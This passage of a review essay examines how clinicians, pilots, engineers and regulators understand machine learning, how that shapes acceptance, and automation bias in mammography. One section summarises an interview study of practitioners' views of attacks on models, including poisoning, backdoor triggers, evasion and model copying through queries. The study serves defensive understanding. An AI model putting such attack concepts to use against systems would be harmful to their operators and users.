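Other questionnaires come closer to covering errors, but they still rely on self-assessment. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (2026), medical students rated their ability to explain why an AI system's advice might not suit a particular patient, but they didn't have to explain an actual recommendation. The students in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) rated their technical understanding of AI well below the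 middle of the scale, but their ability to use it and judge it critically well above. They could be right, because people can learn where a system fails without knowing how it works. However, the pilots in the simulator were also good at routine tasks, and that didn't prepare them for the unusual ones.

No known study from 2024 to 2026 compares clinicians' ratings of their own AI knowledge with their scores on a test of it. The nearest evidence is in *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* (2026). In interviews for that study, six of 13 sources suggested that many people who claimed "high knowledge" of AI understood it only at the level of popular science. The study treats this as a marginal observation, and it rests on impressions from interviews rather than test scores. Outside AI, *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students* notes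 that medical students' self-assessments are often too high or too low, so some clinicians who rate their AI knowledge as low may be underrating it.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) tested doctors' judgement of an AI system case by case. Ten physicians in Japan each worked through 20 cases with a diagnostic system, and they were right about whether to trust it 123 times out of 200 (61.5%). This is better evidence than a self-rating, but a physician can correctly distrust a diagnosis just because it doesn't fit the patient, without knowing why the system got it wrong.

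### Asking clinicians to explain a model's mistakes

Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to explain automation surprises, but none of these machine-learning studies asked professionals to explain a system's actual errors. In interviews, most clinicians who used TREWS could not explain how its logic differed from that of the older alert. This comes fairly close, but the interviewers asked about the system in general, not about particular mistakes.

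The answers in such a study would be harder to mark. Engineers can usually trace an autopilot's surprising behavior to a rule, so there is a right answer. But when a predictive model gives a low score to a patient who turns out to have sepsis, even the people who built the model may have no short explanation.

Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing errors whose causes they already know. One patient's score might have stayed low because a blood test result arrived late, and another's because the only warning sign was in a written note that the model didn't use. A third patient might have come from a group that was rare in the training data. Clinicians would read each case and say what they thought had happened. It would also help to include a patient with a score of 20% who did develop sepsis, since the best answer may be that the model made no mistake.

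## What engineers and safety assessors believe about machine learning

Engineers and safety assessors know far more about software than most pilots or nurses, but their mental models of machine learning can also be incomplete. Many learned their trade on conventional software. The evidence about their beliefs comes mainly from interviews with small groups of professionals, and it covers predictive models, or AI in general, much more than LLMs.

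### How developers picture an attack on a model

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people who worked with machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Nine of the 14 who described their education had a PhD. Three worked in healthcare and the others in fields such as business intelligence and computer vision, so most were not in safety-critical work.

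Each participant described a project, drew its workflow on a digital whiteboard and marked where an attacker might strike. The researchers then described particular attacks and asked how each could happen in that project. Five of the 15 participants mentioned no attack specific to machine learning until the researchers asked.

Such attacks exploit the way a model learns or responds. Many don't require breaking into a computer, but several participants still explained them as break-ins.

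| Attack | What the attacker does | What one participant thought it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong | Knowing where the company runs the model and which keys it uses |
| Poisoning | Slips bad examples into the training data | Getting through Google's cloud infrastructure |
| Backdoor | Makes the model respond to a secret trigger | A malicious Python module, a piece of ready-made code |
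| Membership inference | Works out from the model's answers whether it learned from a certain record | Logging in to the company's computer |

Some of these answers were reasonable. An intruder in a company's cloud account could tamper with its training data, and "backdoor" had an older meaning in software security. But a developer who thinks of poisoning only as a break-in may protect the servers and overlook bad examples that users submit through the product.

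Participants assumed ordinary security threats were real but were more doubtful about attacks on models. Seven questioned whether an attacker would have the motive or ability. One, whose company let users upload images, was not worried about poisoning because "we have not observed that much yet". This is weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack may go unnoticed. Another participant had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud.

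The participants saw machine learning in a wider context than many academic researchers, who tend to study attacks on a single model. Six described projects with several uses of machine learning or several workflows, and five described the larger system around the model. One said that "the models are chained one after the other", which means an error in the first could affect the rest.

As with the doctors and pilots, participants' self-ratings were a poor guide to what they knew. One participant reported knowing a lot about these attacks but associated poisoning only with neural networks, although it also works on other kinds of model. Another reported knowing nothing about them but correctly explained how someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and training a new model on its outputs.

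Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019 but also say they had to hold them online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so 2020 seems more likely. Developers may have become more aware of these attacks since then.

### Writing requirements for a system that learns from examples

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on safety in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. They interviewed ten people from five companies and a university research project about machine learning in critical systems such as automated driving. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager.

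In conventional development, engineers write down what a component must do, then build and test it against that description. For a learned component, they also have to specify the training data, which the interviewees found difficult. A requirement that images contain a road, for example, doesn't specify what kind of road. One interviewee asked how much of the data should come from darkness, rain or snow. Another was told to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Teams often relied on habits that nobody had properly documented.

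They had similar trouble with runtime monitors, which check a model while it is running and can reject its output. To specify a monitor, engineers need to know what a failure looks like. In conventional software, they can analyse how a fault in one part spreads to others, but four interviewees said they could see only what went into the model and what came out. In one interviewee's case, the obstacle was a supplier that did not want to share the details, rather than the technology.

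A monitor can also reject correct outputs. If a camera model detects 95 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 4% of those detections, the car responds to only about 91. The monitor may still be worthwhile if it removes enough dangerous errors, but adding it does not automatically make the car safer.

Five interviewees said current safety standards gave them little suitable guidance. One pointed out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers failure rates for hardware but regulates software through the development process. Companies therefore often made a conventional monitor, rather than the model, responsible for safety. One interviewee objected that safety should come from "the combination of the two".

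These engineers knew that their usual methods did not fit machine learning and were unsure what should replace them. They had no obviously false theory of it, but the interviews can't show how accurate their mental models were, because Heyn and colleagues asked about difficulties and did not test understanding.

### Whether neural networks are random

Engineers sometimes explain a neural network's surprising behaviour by calling it random. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* comes close to this when it refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", where "stochastic" means involving chance. The same document also describes some AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", which give the same output whenever they receive the same input.

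Training usually starts with random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so two models trained on the same data can make different mistakes. Chance also affects the wording of many LLM answers, but a camera system that finds runways normally gives the same answer to the same image, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers.

Nobody can reliably predict such a model's answer to a new image without running it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes a well-known example. Researchers changed a picture of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, labelled it an ostrich. The same altered picture should fool the same network every time, because the error was not random.

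Whether a detector's errors are independent affects how engineers design backups. Suppose a runway detector misses one runway in 1,000. If the misses were independent random events, two detectors would both miss about one runway in a million. But two identical copies that receive the same image will miss the same runways, so the second copy adds no protection against these errors. The aircraft needs a backup that fails for different reasons, such as a radio receiver.

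The National Academies committee more accurately calls machine learning "statistical" because training reduces errors across many examples without guaranteeing the right answer for any new one.

### Whether a deployed model keeps learning

Some experts also speak as if models keep learning in use. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI. One said that a machine-learning system certified today is "maybe different five years after". Another questioned whether anyone should try to certify a system with "an evolving behavior by design".

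Yet according to the article, neither Europe nor the United States allows a system to learn during flight. Developers can use data from flights to train a new version, but that version needs certification again. The experts may have been thinking of future systems, since they were discussing how the rules would have to change.

For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 2019 about a hypothetical AI-controlled infusion pump. They included five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. Participants saw "AI evolution" as a major challenge for rules that assume a device stays the same. One solution, already used for many deployed models, was to lock the algorithm, train a new version separately and test it before release.

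The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed during operation, from "learning AI", which changes while in use. Engineers can assess a learned system before use and assess each later version the same way. For a learning system, they would have to show that the learning process stays safe. The FAA gives learning systems a lower priority and expected research on them to take more than three years.

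Distribution shift can still make a fixed model perform worse, such as when an airport installs new runway lights. The expert who expected a different system after five years could therefore be right that its performance would change but wrong about why. Engineers who shared that theory might look for something the model had learned instead of checking what had changed at the airport.

### Whether enough testing can prove a model safe

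An aviation regulator in Hayes and Skogstad's study compared a machine-learning component to a light bulb, which has a known average time between failures. The regulator expected designers to know how well the component performed and decide whether that was good enough. A developer whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed thought AI should need the same evidence as any other medical device. Neither said that testing alone could prove a model safe, but the light bulb comparison makes showing that a model is safe sound easier than it is.

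Testing can show how often a fixed model fails if the test cases are like those it will receive in use. Light bulbs mostly fail through wear, so testing a sample under normal conditions reveals a lot about the rest, whereas a model's failures depend on the cases it receives. Its failure rate can therefore change suddenly even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a medical imaging model is wrong about 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At the university hospital that tested it, 2% of cases are rare, so its overall error rate is about 1.4%. At a rural hospital where the same kinds of rare cases make up 30% of the total, its error rate is 6.7%. The National Academies committee warns that such problems are common when a model moves from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients.

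The committee also contrasts a 5% error rate, which it calls excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical systems may need. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet rate is the share of pictures labelled wrongly, while safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and many wrong labels would do no harm. But testing can't come close to confirming that a system meets the safety target. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years if only one copy were tested.

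To show that conventional aircraft software is safe, engineers test it, but they also write requirements for the aircraft, break them down into requirements for each system and component, and check every link between them. The FAA explains that machine learning breaks this chain, because a designer can't trace thousands of weights back to a requirement. Engineers then have to rely more heavily on tests.

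The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as part of the answer, but these tests also depend on assumptions. For instance, engineers testing whether a car can recognise that an object is unfamiliar have to choose which objects to use. According to the National Academies committee, they can't check before deployment whether those objects represent what the car will encounter.

The regulator who made the light bulb comparison also said that machine learning does not remember special cases and turns everything into general rules. This is partly wrong, since models can memorise individual examples, which helps attackers work out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. But the regulator had good reason to worry about rare cases, because training that minimises average error can lower a model's accuracy on them to raise it on common ones.

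### Why the FAA avoids calling AI a co-pilot

The FAA tells engineers to "treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a co-pilot. Personifying AI could blur who is responsible for safety and lead pilots to expect it to fail as a person would. The four pilots who imagined an "AI human" in the cockpit were personifying it.

The FAA does not entirely follow its own advice, since its definition of AI includes systems that "perceive real and virtual environments" and "conceptualize" what they perceive. Such words are hard to avoid, and they do little harm if readers already know what the system does.

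Words like "noticed" can be more misleading after an accident. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver "noticed" the white side of a truck against a bright sky. US accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system could not do so. "Noticed" makes this sound like a momentary lapse, when the same system could fail in the same way again.

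### The designer's model and the operator's

Dobbe's chapter applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. In her scheme, designers and operators have separate mental models of a system, and either model can differ from the actual system. Formal comparison looks for mistakes in the operator's model, while Leveson's scheme also allows for mistakes in the designer's.

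Designers write procedures for using a system, and operators then adapt them because they are short of time, face other pressures or discover a safer method. Designers usually lack the operators' first-hand experience, so they may keep planning for a way of working that no longer exists. Dobbe adds that other people affected by the system, who might include pedestrians near an automated car, also form ideas about how it will behave. He recommends that all these groups regularly compare and update their mental models.

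His main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. Investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency.

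Dobbe interprets the crash as a failure to align the mental models of designers and operators. If Uber's engineers expected a driver to stay alert through long uneventful periods, they misunderstood the driver's job, however well they knew the software. But the findings he quotes concern the company's procedures and supervision and don't establish what anyone believed. The driver could have looked at her phone even if she knew exactly what the car couldn't do.

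The case therefore better supports Leveson's broader advice to change the conditions that make operator errors likely. She recommends giving operators more than one way to keep a system safe, enough time to act in stages, and a chance to notice and reverse their mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee describes "a substantial scientific divide" between machine-learning engineers and safety engineers, who have different methods, standards and cultures and rarely work together.

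| Question | Safety engineering | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What should the component do? | Follow a written specification | Reproduce the pattern in a set of examples |
| Where will it work? | In conditions that engineers define in advance | Wherever the data apply, often across many settings |
| How should engineers deal with errors? | Identify each hazard and reduce its risk | Reduce the average error |
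| How do they treat uncertainty? | Remove as much as possible | Estimate it and allow for it |

The committee criticises machine-learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and describes the safety community as sceptical of AI. These are expert judgements made without surveying either group, and many engineers will not fit the pattern. It does match one account from Hayes and Skogstad's interviews, in which AI designers from other industries overlooked rare cases until aviation regulators raised them.

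### Caution as a standard of evidence

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that their caution has little to do with misunderstanding AI. An assessor may know that a runway detector is fixed and deterministic and still refuse to approve it, because the burden of proof is on its developers and they have not shown that it is safe enough. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing assurance practices do not cover the data-driven part of machine learning, so developers may not have an accepted way to provide the evidence.

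The FAA's approach supports this reply. The agency wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, and it puts fixed models ahead of those that learn in operation. A regulator that simply feared AI would have little reason to make these distinctions. One participant in Sujan and colleagues' study similarly estimated that about 80% of existing practice for medical devices would also apply to AI, leaving about 20% for new standards.

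False beliefs can lead even a cautious engineer to ask for the wrong evidence. An assessor who thinks a fixed model keeps learning might demand proof that its weights are stable and forget to ask whether anyone is checking for distribution shift.

The standards also depend partly on shared belief. One of the aviation experts said everyone is convinced an aircraft is safe if it has a certificate and its crew follows the procedures, although both cover only a limited number of situations. The expert called this "a kind of social hypocrisy". Aviation's safety record suggests the system works well anyway, but some of that record may be due to designs that change slowly and build up many flight hours. Several of the experts expected AI to change much faster.

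## How beliefs about AI affect whether professionals accept it

Like safety assessors, the people who would have to work with an AI system can understand it well and still reject it, so low acceptance in a survey isn't necessarily due to ignorance. Most of the evidence comes from asking professionals about AI in general or about systems they have never used.

### Belief, trust and willingness to use

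Suppose an airline offers its pilots a predictive model that warns them when to abandon a landing. A pilot may believe that the model usually detects a bad approach. The pilot trusts the model if they expect it to work safely and reliably, and accepts it if they are willing to fly with it.

Professionals often accept the models they trust and reject the ones they don't, but not always. A pilot might trust a model but refuse to use it because the airline could keep its warnings as evidence against her. Teaching her more about the model wouldn't change her mind. Another pilot might doubt the model's warnings but accept it anyway because he can ignore them.

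### Eight scenarios from European aviation

In the survey that Berlenga reported, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked respondents to rate their trust, acceptance and comfort separately, from 1 to 7, for each of eight hypothetical uses of AI. Comfort meant a relaxed feeling free of negative thoughts.

EASA recruited respondents through its own AI community and online, and received 231 valid responses in three weeks. All respondents worked in aviation and had some connection with AI, and 76% worked with it directly. More than three-quarters had over ten years' experience, and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. They rated their knowledge of AI in aviation at 3.5 out of 5 on average, so they may have known more about it than most of their colleagues. Everyone had to imagine working as a pilot, a controller and a mechanic, and the published results don't give the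 number who actually held each job.

| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Would not accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI on the ground monitors a lone pilot's heart, brain and eyes to judge workload | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 35% |
| AI can abandon a landing by itself, but the pilot can override it | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 34% |
| AI grades an aircraft's structure from a drone's scan, and a mechanic signs it off | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 35% |
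| AI assigns airlines to airport gates and may favour some of them | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 24% |
| AI plans crew rosters using details of people's private lives | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 38% |
| AI listens for misunderstandings on the radio and interrupts some speakers more than others | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 29% |
| Controllers must take over after a cyberattack disables the AI that they supervise | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 49% |
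| An AI controller works alongside a human one | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 20% |

The average of all these scores is 4.4. In a press release, EASA (2025) called this the professionals' average acceptance of AI, but that figure also includes scores for comfort and trust. The average for acceptance alone was slightly lower, at 4.34.

A bigger problem is that the questions changed meaning between scenarios. For the health monitoring and the radio, "trust" meant confidence that personal data would stay private. For the cyberattack, all three questions were about whether people felt ready to work without the AI. The low scores there reflect worry about lost skills and are weak evidence of whether people trusted the AI. Without that scenario, the average rises to 4.5.

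Berlenga also treats 3.5 as the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, but the midpoint is 4, so the trust score of 3.86 for health monitoring is slightly negative.

Acceptance was higher than trust for health monitoring and lower for rostering. Only 37% of those who answered had any trust that their health data would stay private, yet 52% leaned towards accepting the monitoring. For rosters, 57% trusted the AI to take proper account of their constraints, but only 45% leaned towards letting it use their personal data, so some people evidently thought the system could work well but still did not want it.

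In the survey, 171 of 231 respondents (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although the survey's summary gives the share as two-thirds. "Rejected" means any acceptance score from 1 to 3, so it includes people who only tended not to accept a scenario. No scenario was rejected by a majority.

The rejections in the table total 517, about three for each of those 171 people. If they had been spread at random across all 231 respondents, more than 90% of respondents would have rejected at least one scenario. Objections were therefore concentrated among some respondents, whose general attitude to AI or to their employers may have mattered as much as the details of each system. Skipped questions may explain part of this concentration.

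### What would change people's minds

EASA asked people who rejected a scenario what would make it acceptable and whether they had other ethical concerns. It divided their answers into 2,395 items. About 30% concerned the AI systems themselves, 28% their effects on people, 11% the use of data and 6% threats to aviation safety.

These headings don't separate beliefs about how AI works from other objections. For example, EASA put requests for human oversight under "AI-based systems", but someone can fully understand a system and still want a person in charge of it. It is more useful to sort individual comments by what could resolve the concerns they raise.

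| What a respondent said, in short | Type of concern | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic systems would abandon too many landings | How AI works | A trial that counts abandoned landings with and without the system |
| AI may miss irony or tone of voice on the radio | How AI works | A test on recorded conversations |
| Body measurements can't show how an individual pilot is coping | How AI works | A comparison with that pilot's performance |
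| AI, like a person, does not act deterministically | How AI works | Giving the system the same input twice |
| A mechanic might face charges over damage that the AI missed | Liability | Law and contracts |
| An airline could use monitoring data against its pilots | Privacy | Rules on who can see the data |
| Managers would use AI as an excuse to cut costs | Jobs | An agreement on staffing |
| People who rarely do a task lose the ability to do it | Skill | Regular practice without the AI |

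The belief about skill can also be tested, but explaining the AI would not remove it because it is about people. Some comments combined both kinds of concern. One respondent distrusted the science behind the health monitoring and also had "absolutely zero trust" that managers wouldn't use it to save money. A good validation study could address only the distrust of the science.

Technical knowledge could not remove many of the concerns. In the health monitoring scenario, 310 of the 580 items came under effects on people or the use of data, compared with 115 under AI systems. In the aircraft inspection scenario, 47 items were about where a mechanic's responsibility ended, and 20 were requests for deeper knowledge of the system or its calculations. Across the whole survey, EASA filed only 60 items under "explainability", although it filed some requests for transparency under other categories.

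The counts are rough, since one person could supply many items. EASA also didn't ask people why they accepted a scenario, so the figures can't show whether anyone accepted the landing system because they wrongly thought it could never fail.

Most respondents thought the AI's human colleague should not take the blame for its mistakes. When they imagined an AI controller letting two aircraft get too close, 34% held the organisation running air traffic control responsible and only 13% chose the human colleague. Nearly all (98%) wanted rules on accountability. One feared that the automation's mistakes "would be made mine".

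### The pilots' associations' conditions

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, made liability and data main concerns in their joint position of December 2025. They want developers to use data from pilots and other aviation workers only with the workers' collective consent, and to compensate them if a product built on that data makes money. They also say that flight data pilots agreed to share for safety monitoring should not be used as evidence to discipline them.

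The associations also want to limit what AI can do. In their view, it should offer a pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them, with a confidence level for each. The pilot should choose whether to act and be able to override any automation that depends on AI. The associations consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance.

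They want "calibrated trust", which matches what a system can actually do, rather than more trust for its own sake. They think this trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of the system's limits, and that promoting trust as a "branding exercise" would make AI less safe.

Some of these demands don't depend on how well the AI works. The associations' rules would not let a system abandon a landing by itself, even if it made better decisions than the crew. Half of the people who answered EASA's question leaned towards accepting such a system, and 34% leaned against. The position paper isn't a poll, so it doesn't show how many pilots would set the same limit.

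Other parts of the position rest on testable claims about AI. ECA and IFALPA describe AI as limited in creative and intuitive problem solving, and people as better at knowing what to look for. That is too broad for AI as a whole, but it may be true of a particular cockpit system. Simulator tests with unfamiliar emergencies could show whether it is.

### How useful AI can be less trusted

In the technology acceptance model, a standard theory in research on workplace computing, people who find a technology useful and easy to use form a better attitude towards it, which makes them more likely to intend to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Halawi, Miller and Holley, 2024) applied the model to AI in US commercial aviation and added trust to it. As the model predicts, people who found AI useful and easy to use had better attitudes towards it, and their attitudes affected whether they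 intended to use it. But in some cases, people who found AI more useful trusted it less.

The researchers used path analysis. They drew a diagram of arrows between the things they had measured, such as usefulness, attitude and trust, and estimated the strength of each arrow while holding constant the other factors that point to the same outcome. A negative arrow can therefore be misleading on its own.

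Suppose each extra point of perceived usefulness raises attitude by 0.6 points, and each point of attitude raises trust by 0.7. Usefulness then adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 points of trust through attitude. If its direct effect on trust is −0.2, the total effect is still +0.22, so people who find AI more useful would trust it more overall. The negative direct effect would mean only that, among people with equally good attitudes, those who find AI more useful trust it a little less.

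Expected usefulness and trust may also be in real tension. A mechanic who expects AI to be very useful may expect to depend on it for serious decisions, and so worry more about its mistakes. Path analysis can't establish this, because the researchers choose which way the causal arrows point, and the same answers might fit a diagram in which distrust comes first.

A questionnaire can easily mix up belief, trust and acceptance. In a companion article, *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation*, Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024) measured trust with eight statements. One was that AI can provide reliable results, which is a belief about what it does. Another was that the respondent would be comfortable relying on it for important decisions, which is close to acceptance. A third was that advertising would increase their trust. An average of all eight can't show whether respondents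 had belief, trust or acceptance in mind.

That average was 3.96, where 4 was neutral, so it is better described as neutral. The article reports the difference from 4 as highly significant (p < 0.001), which is hard to believe. With 310 people, a gap of 0.04 could be that significant only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the article's charts show much wider disagreement.

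The sample is uncertain too. The researchers recruited through SurveyMonkey and social media. The article gives the number of professionals as both 310 and 360, and one of its charts includes people under 18.

### Doctors' enthusiasm and conditions

Li, de Mestral and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Canadian vascular surgeons toward artificial intelligence and machine learning*, found enthusiasm for AI among surgeons who said they knew little about it. They surveyed 162 surgeons in early 2022, and 50 replied. Half of these (25) rated their knowledge as poor or very poor, but 66% (33) were excited or very excited about bringing AI into their specialty, so at least eight surgeons were in both groups.

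Most of the surgeons (86%) had little or no concern about being replaced. More were worried about errors that harm patients (42%) and about their profession's lack of AI skills (40%). However, the question about attitude used a scale from "very concerned" to "very excited", so surgeons who were both could not report it. The response rate was also low, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

German physicians attached more conditions to accepting AI. For *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care* (2025), Negash, Gundlack and colleagues held eight focus groups with 39 family doctors and hospital physicians between June 2022 and January 2023. They showed participants a video about a symptom checker, software for dictating notes and a tool that suggested alternative medication. Most participants had little or no experience of AI at work, so they were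 mainly discussing what they might accept.

Most of the physicians were open to AI if experts supervised it and patients' data were safe. Strong scientific evidence would make them more willing to use it, and some wanted developers without a profit motive. The physicians worried about losing time with patients, and about being blamed for everyone else's mistakes if they became the final checkpoint. Family doctors also worried that they would have to pay for the systems themselves. The physicians wanted to adopt AI at their own pace, yet most also favoured making it compulsory in all medical facilities if data protection was good enough.

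Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, come closer to studying acceptance in practice. They interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one medical AI developer, most of whom were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools. Many of the tools performed a single task, such as finding tumours in breast scans or outlining organs before radiotherapy.

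Participants largely accepted these tools, and accepted them more once the tools were part of their routine work. Several did not need to know how a tool produced its answer, because they could judge the same image themselves. Most also assumed that the clinician was responsible. One said an error in interpretation was "always on the radiologist, not on the AI."

Some respondents in the European survey objected to a similar responsibility when they imagined being a mechanic, but in that scenario the usual ways of inspecting the aircraft no longer worked. A radiologist can check an AI's result before signing it off, and someone who can't do that has a better reason to ask who will be responsible for it.

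How an employer introduces a tool also affects whether professionals accept it. Radiologists at one hospital resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early enough, although other hospitals had accepted it. The researchers chose people who were already familiar with AI in cancer care, so the generally favourable views may not be typical.

### Whether understanding brings acceptance

Berlenga concluded from the middling European scores that people had many doubts and that aviation needed more promotion and sharing of knowledge about AI. EASA had asked people to rate their own knowledge, so it could have tested whether those who rated it higher were more accepting of AI, but the published results don't include that comparison. Li and colleagues also asked surgeons about their knowledge and acceptance of AI and did not compare the two.

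The American survey's only proxy for understanding of AI is level of education. People with more education tended to be less willing to rely on AI for important decisions, although the article also describes those with bachelor's degrees as the most comfortable. This reveals little about the effect of understanding AI, because someone can earn an advanced degree, in history for example, without learning how a predictive model works.

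*AI Trustworthiness and Student Pilots* reports preliminary results from 106 trainee pilots in Turkey. Those who were more anxious about AI's complexity and unintended consequences also had more positive attitudes towards it. Perhaps students who follow AI closely find more to both like and worry about. The result is only a correlation, and anxiety about complexity is not a measure of understanding.

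Even a clear link between knowledge of AI and acceptance of it would not show that knowledge causes acceptance. Learning about AI might make a surgeon more willing to use it, but a surgeon who already likes AI is also more likely to read about it. Good tools at a hospital may also lead staff both to understand AI and to accept it.

Some of the clinicians Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed thought that familiarity with technology made AI easier to accept but also made people more critical, because they wanted to know more about how a tool worked before fully accepting it. Most of the clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis model accepted it even though they couldn't explain it. A doctor who assumes that all AI is like ChatGPT may accept or refuse a product based on a mistaken idea of what it does.

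Experience can also lower acceptance, as it did for clinicians who were less comfortable with AI after a trial of it. Staff can become less willing to use a tool because they have learned about a real fault in it. One hospital described by Khumalo and Alaqra tested a commercial tool before buying it, then found that it raised too many false alarms in daily work.

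## How beliefs about AI affect checking and overriding it

Employers that adopt an AI system usually expect the professionals who use it to catch its mistakes. Whether those professionals do so depends partly on what they believe about the system.

A sepsis model that doesn't use admission notes can miss patients whose only early sign is in a note. To override it for one of these patients, a nurse has to expect such misses and notice that this patient is one of them, although the score looks like any other. She also has to know what her own judgement adds, because if she thinks the model already takes into account everything she knows, she has little reason to trust her impression over a system that is usually right.

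*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes studies in which participants made many decisions with an AI's advice. They adjusted how much they relied on it according to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy. Even when nobody told them the right answers, people could judge an AI by checking it on questions they felt sure about. Beginners have fewer such questions. Steyvers and Kumar also warn that people working with complex industrial or military systems may not fully understand them and may rely on them indiscriminately.

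### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what radiologists do when an AI's advice is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The system was simulated, so the experiment shows how professionals respond to advice they attribute to AI.

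The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the radiologists' experience as given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
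| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests.

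The radiologists rejected some of the suggestions. The inexperienced group rejected about 20% of the correct ones, and when the suggestion was wrong, they chose the right category only about 20% of the time. They may have rejected more than 20% of the wrong suggestions, sometimes choosing another wrong category instead, but these figures are no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The very experienced group rejected about 18% of the correct suggestions and at least 45% of the wrong ones.

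A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. Even the very experienced group therefore gained almost nothing from checking, because the correct suggestions they rejected nearly cancelled out the errors they caught.

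The experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

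Results from real screening are more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. A system can mislead radiologists when it is wrong and still help them find more cancers overall.

### Mistaken belief, deference or lack of effort

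The radiologists may have followed wrong suggestions because the AI's correct suggestions on the first ten mammograms led them to overestimate its accuracy. A system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of making ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had good reason to expect fewer errors. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, and following the AI is a sensible choice for someone who believes both.

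They may also have deferred to the system for reasons that had little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People who are unsure of an answer may follow any source that seems competent, and teaching them more about AI might not change that.

The evidence for a lack of effort is weaker. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that average reading times fell during the experiment. The radiologists could have been checking less carefully or getting used to the software.

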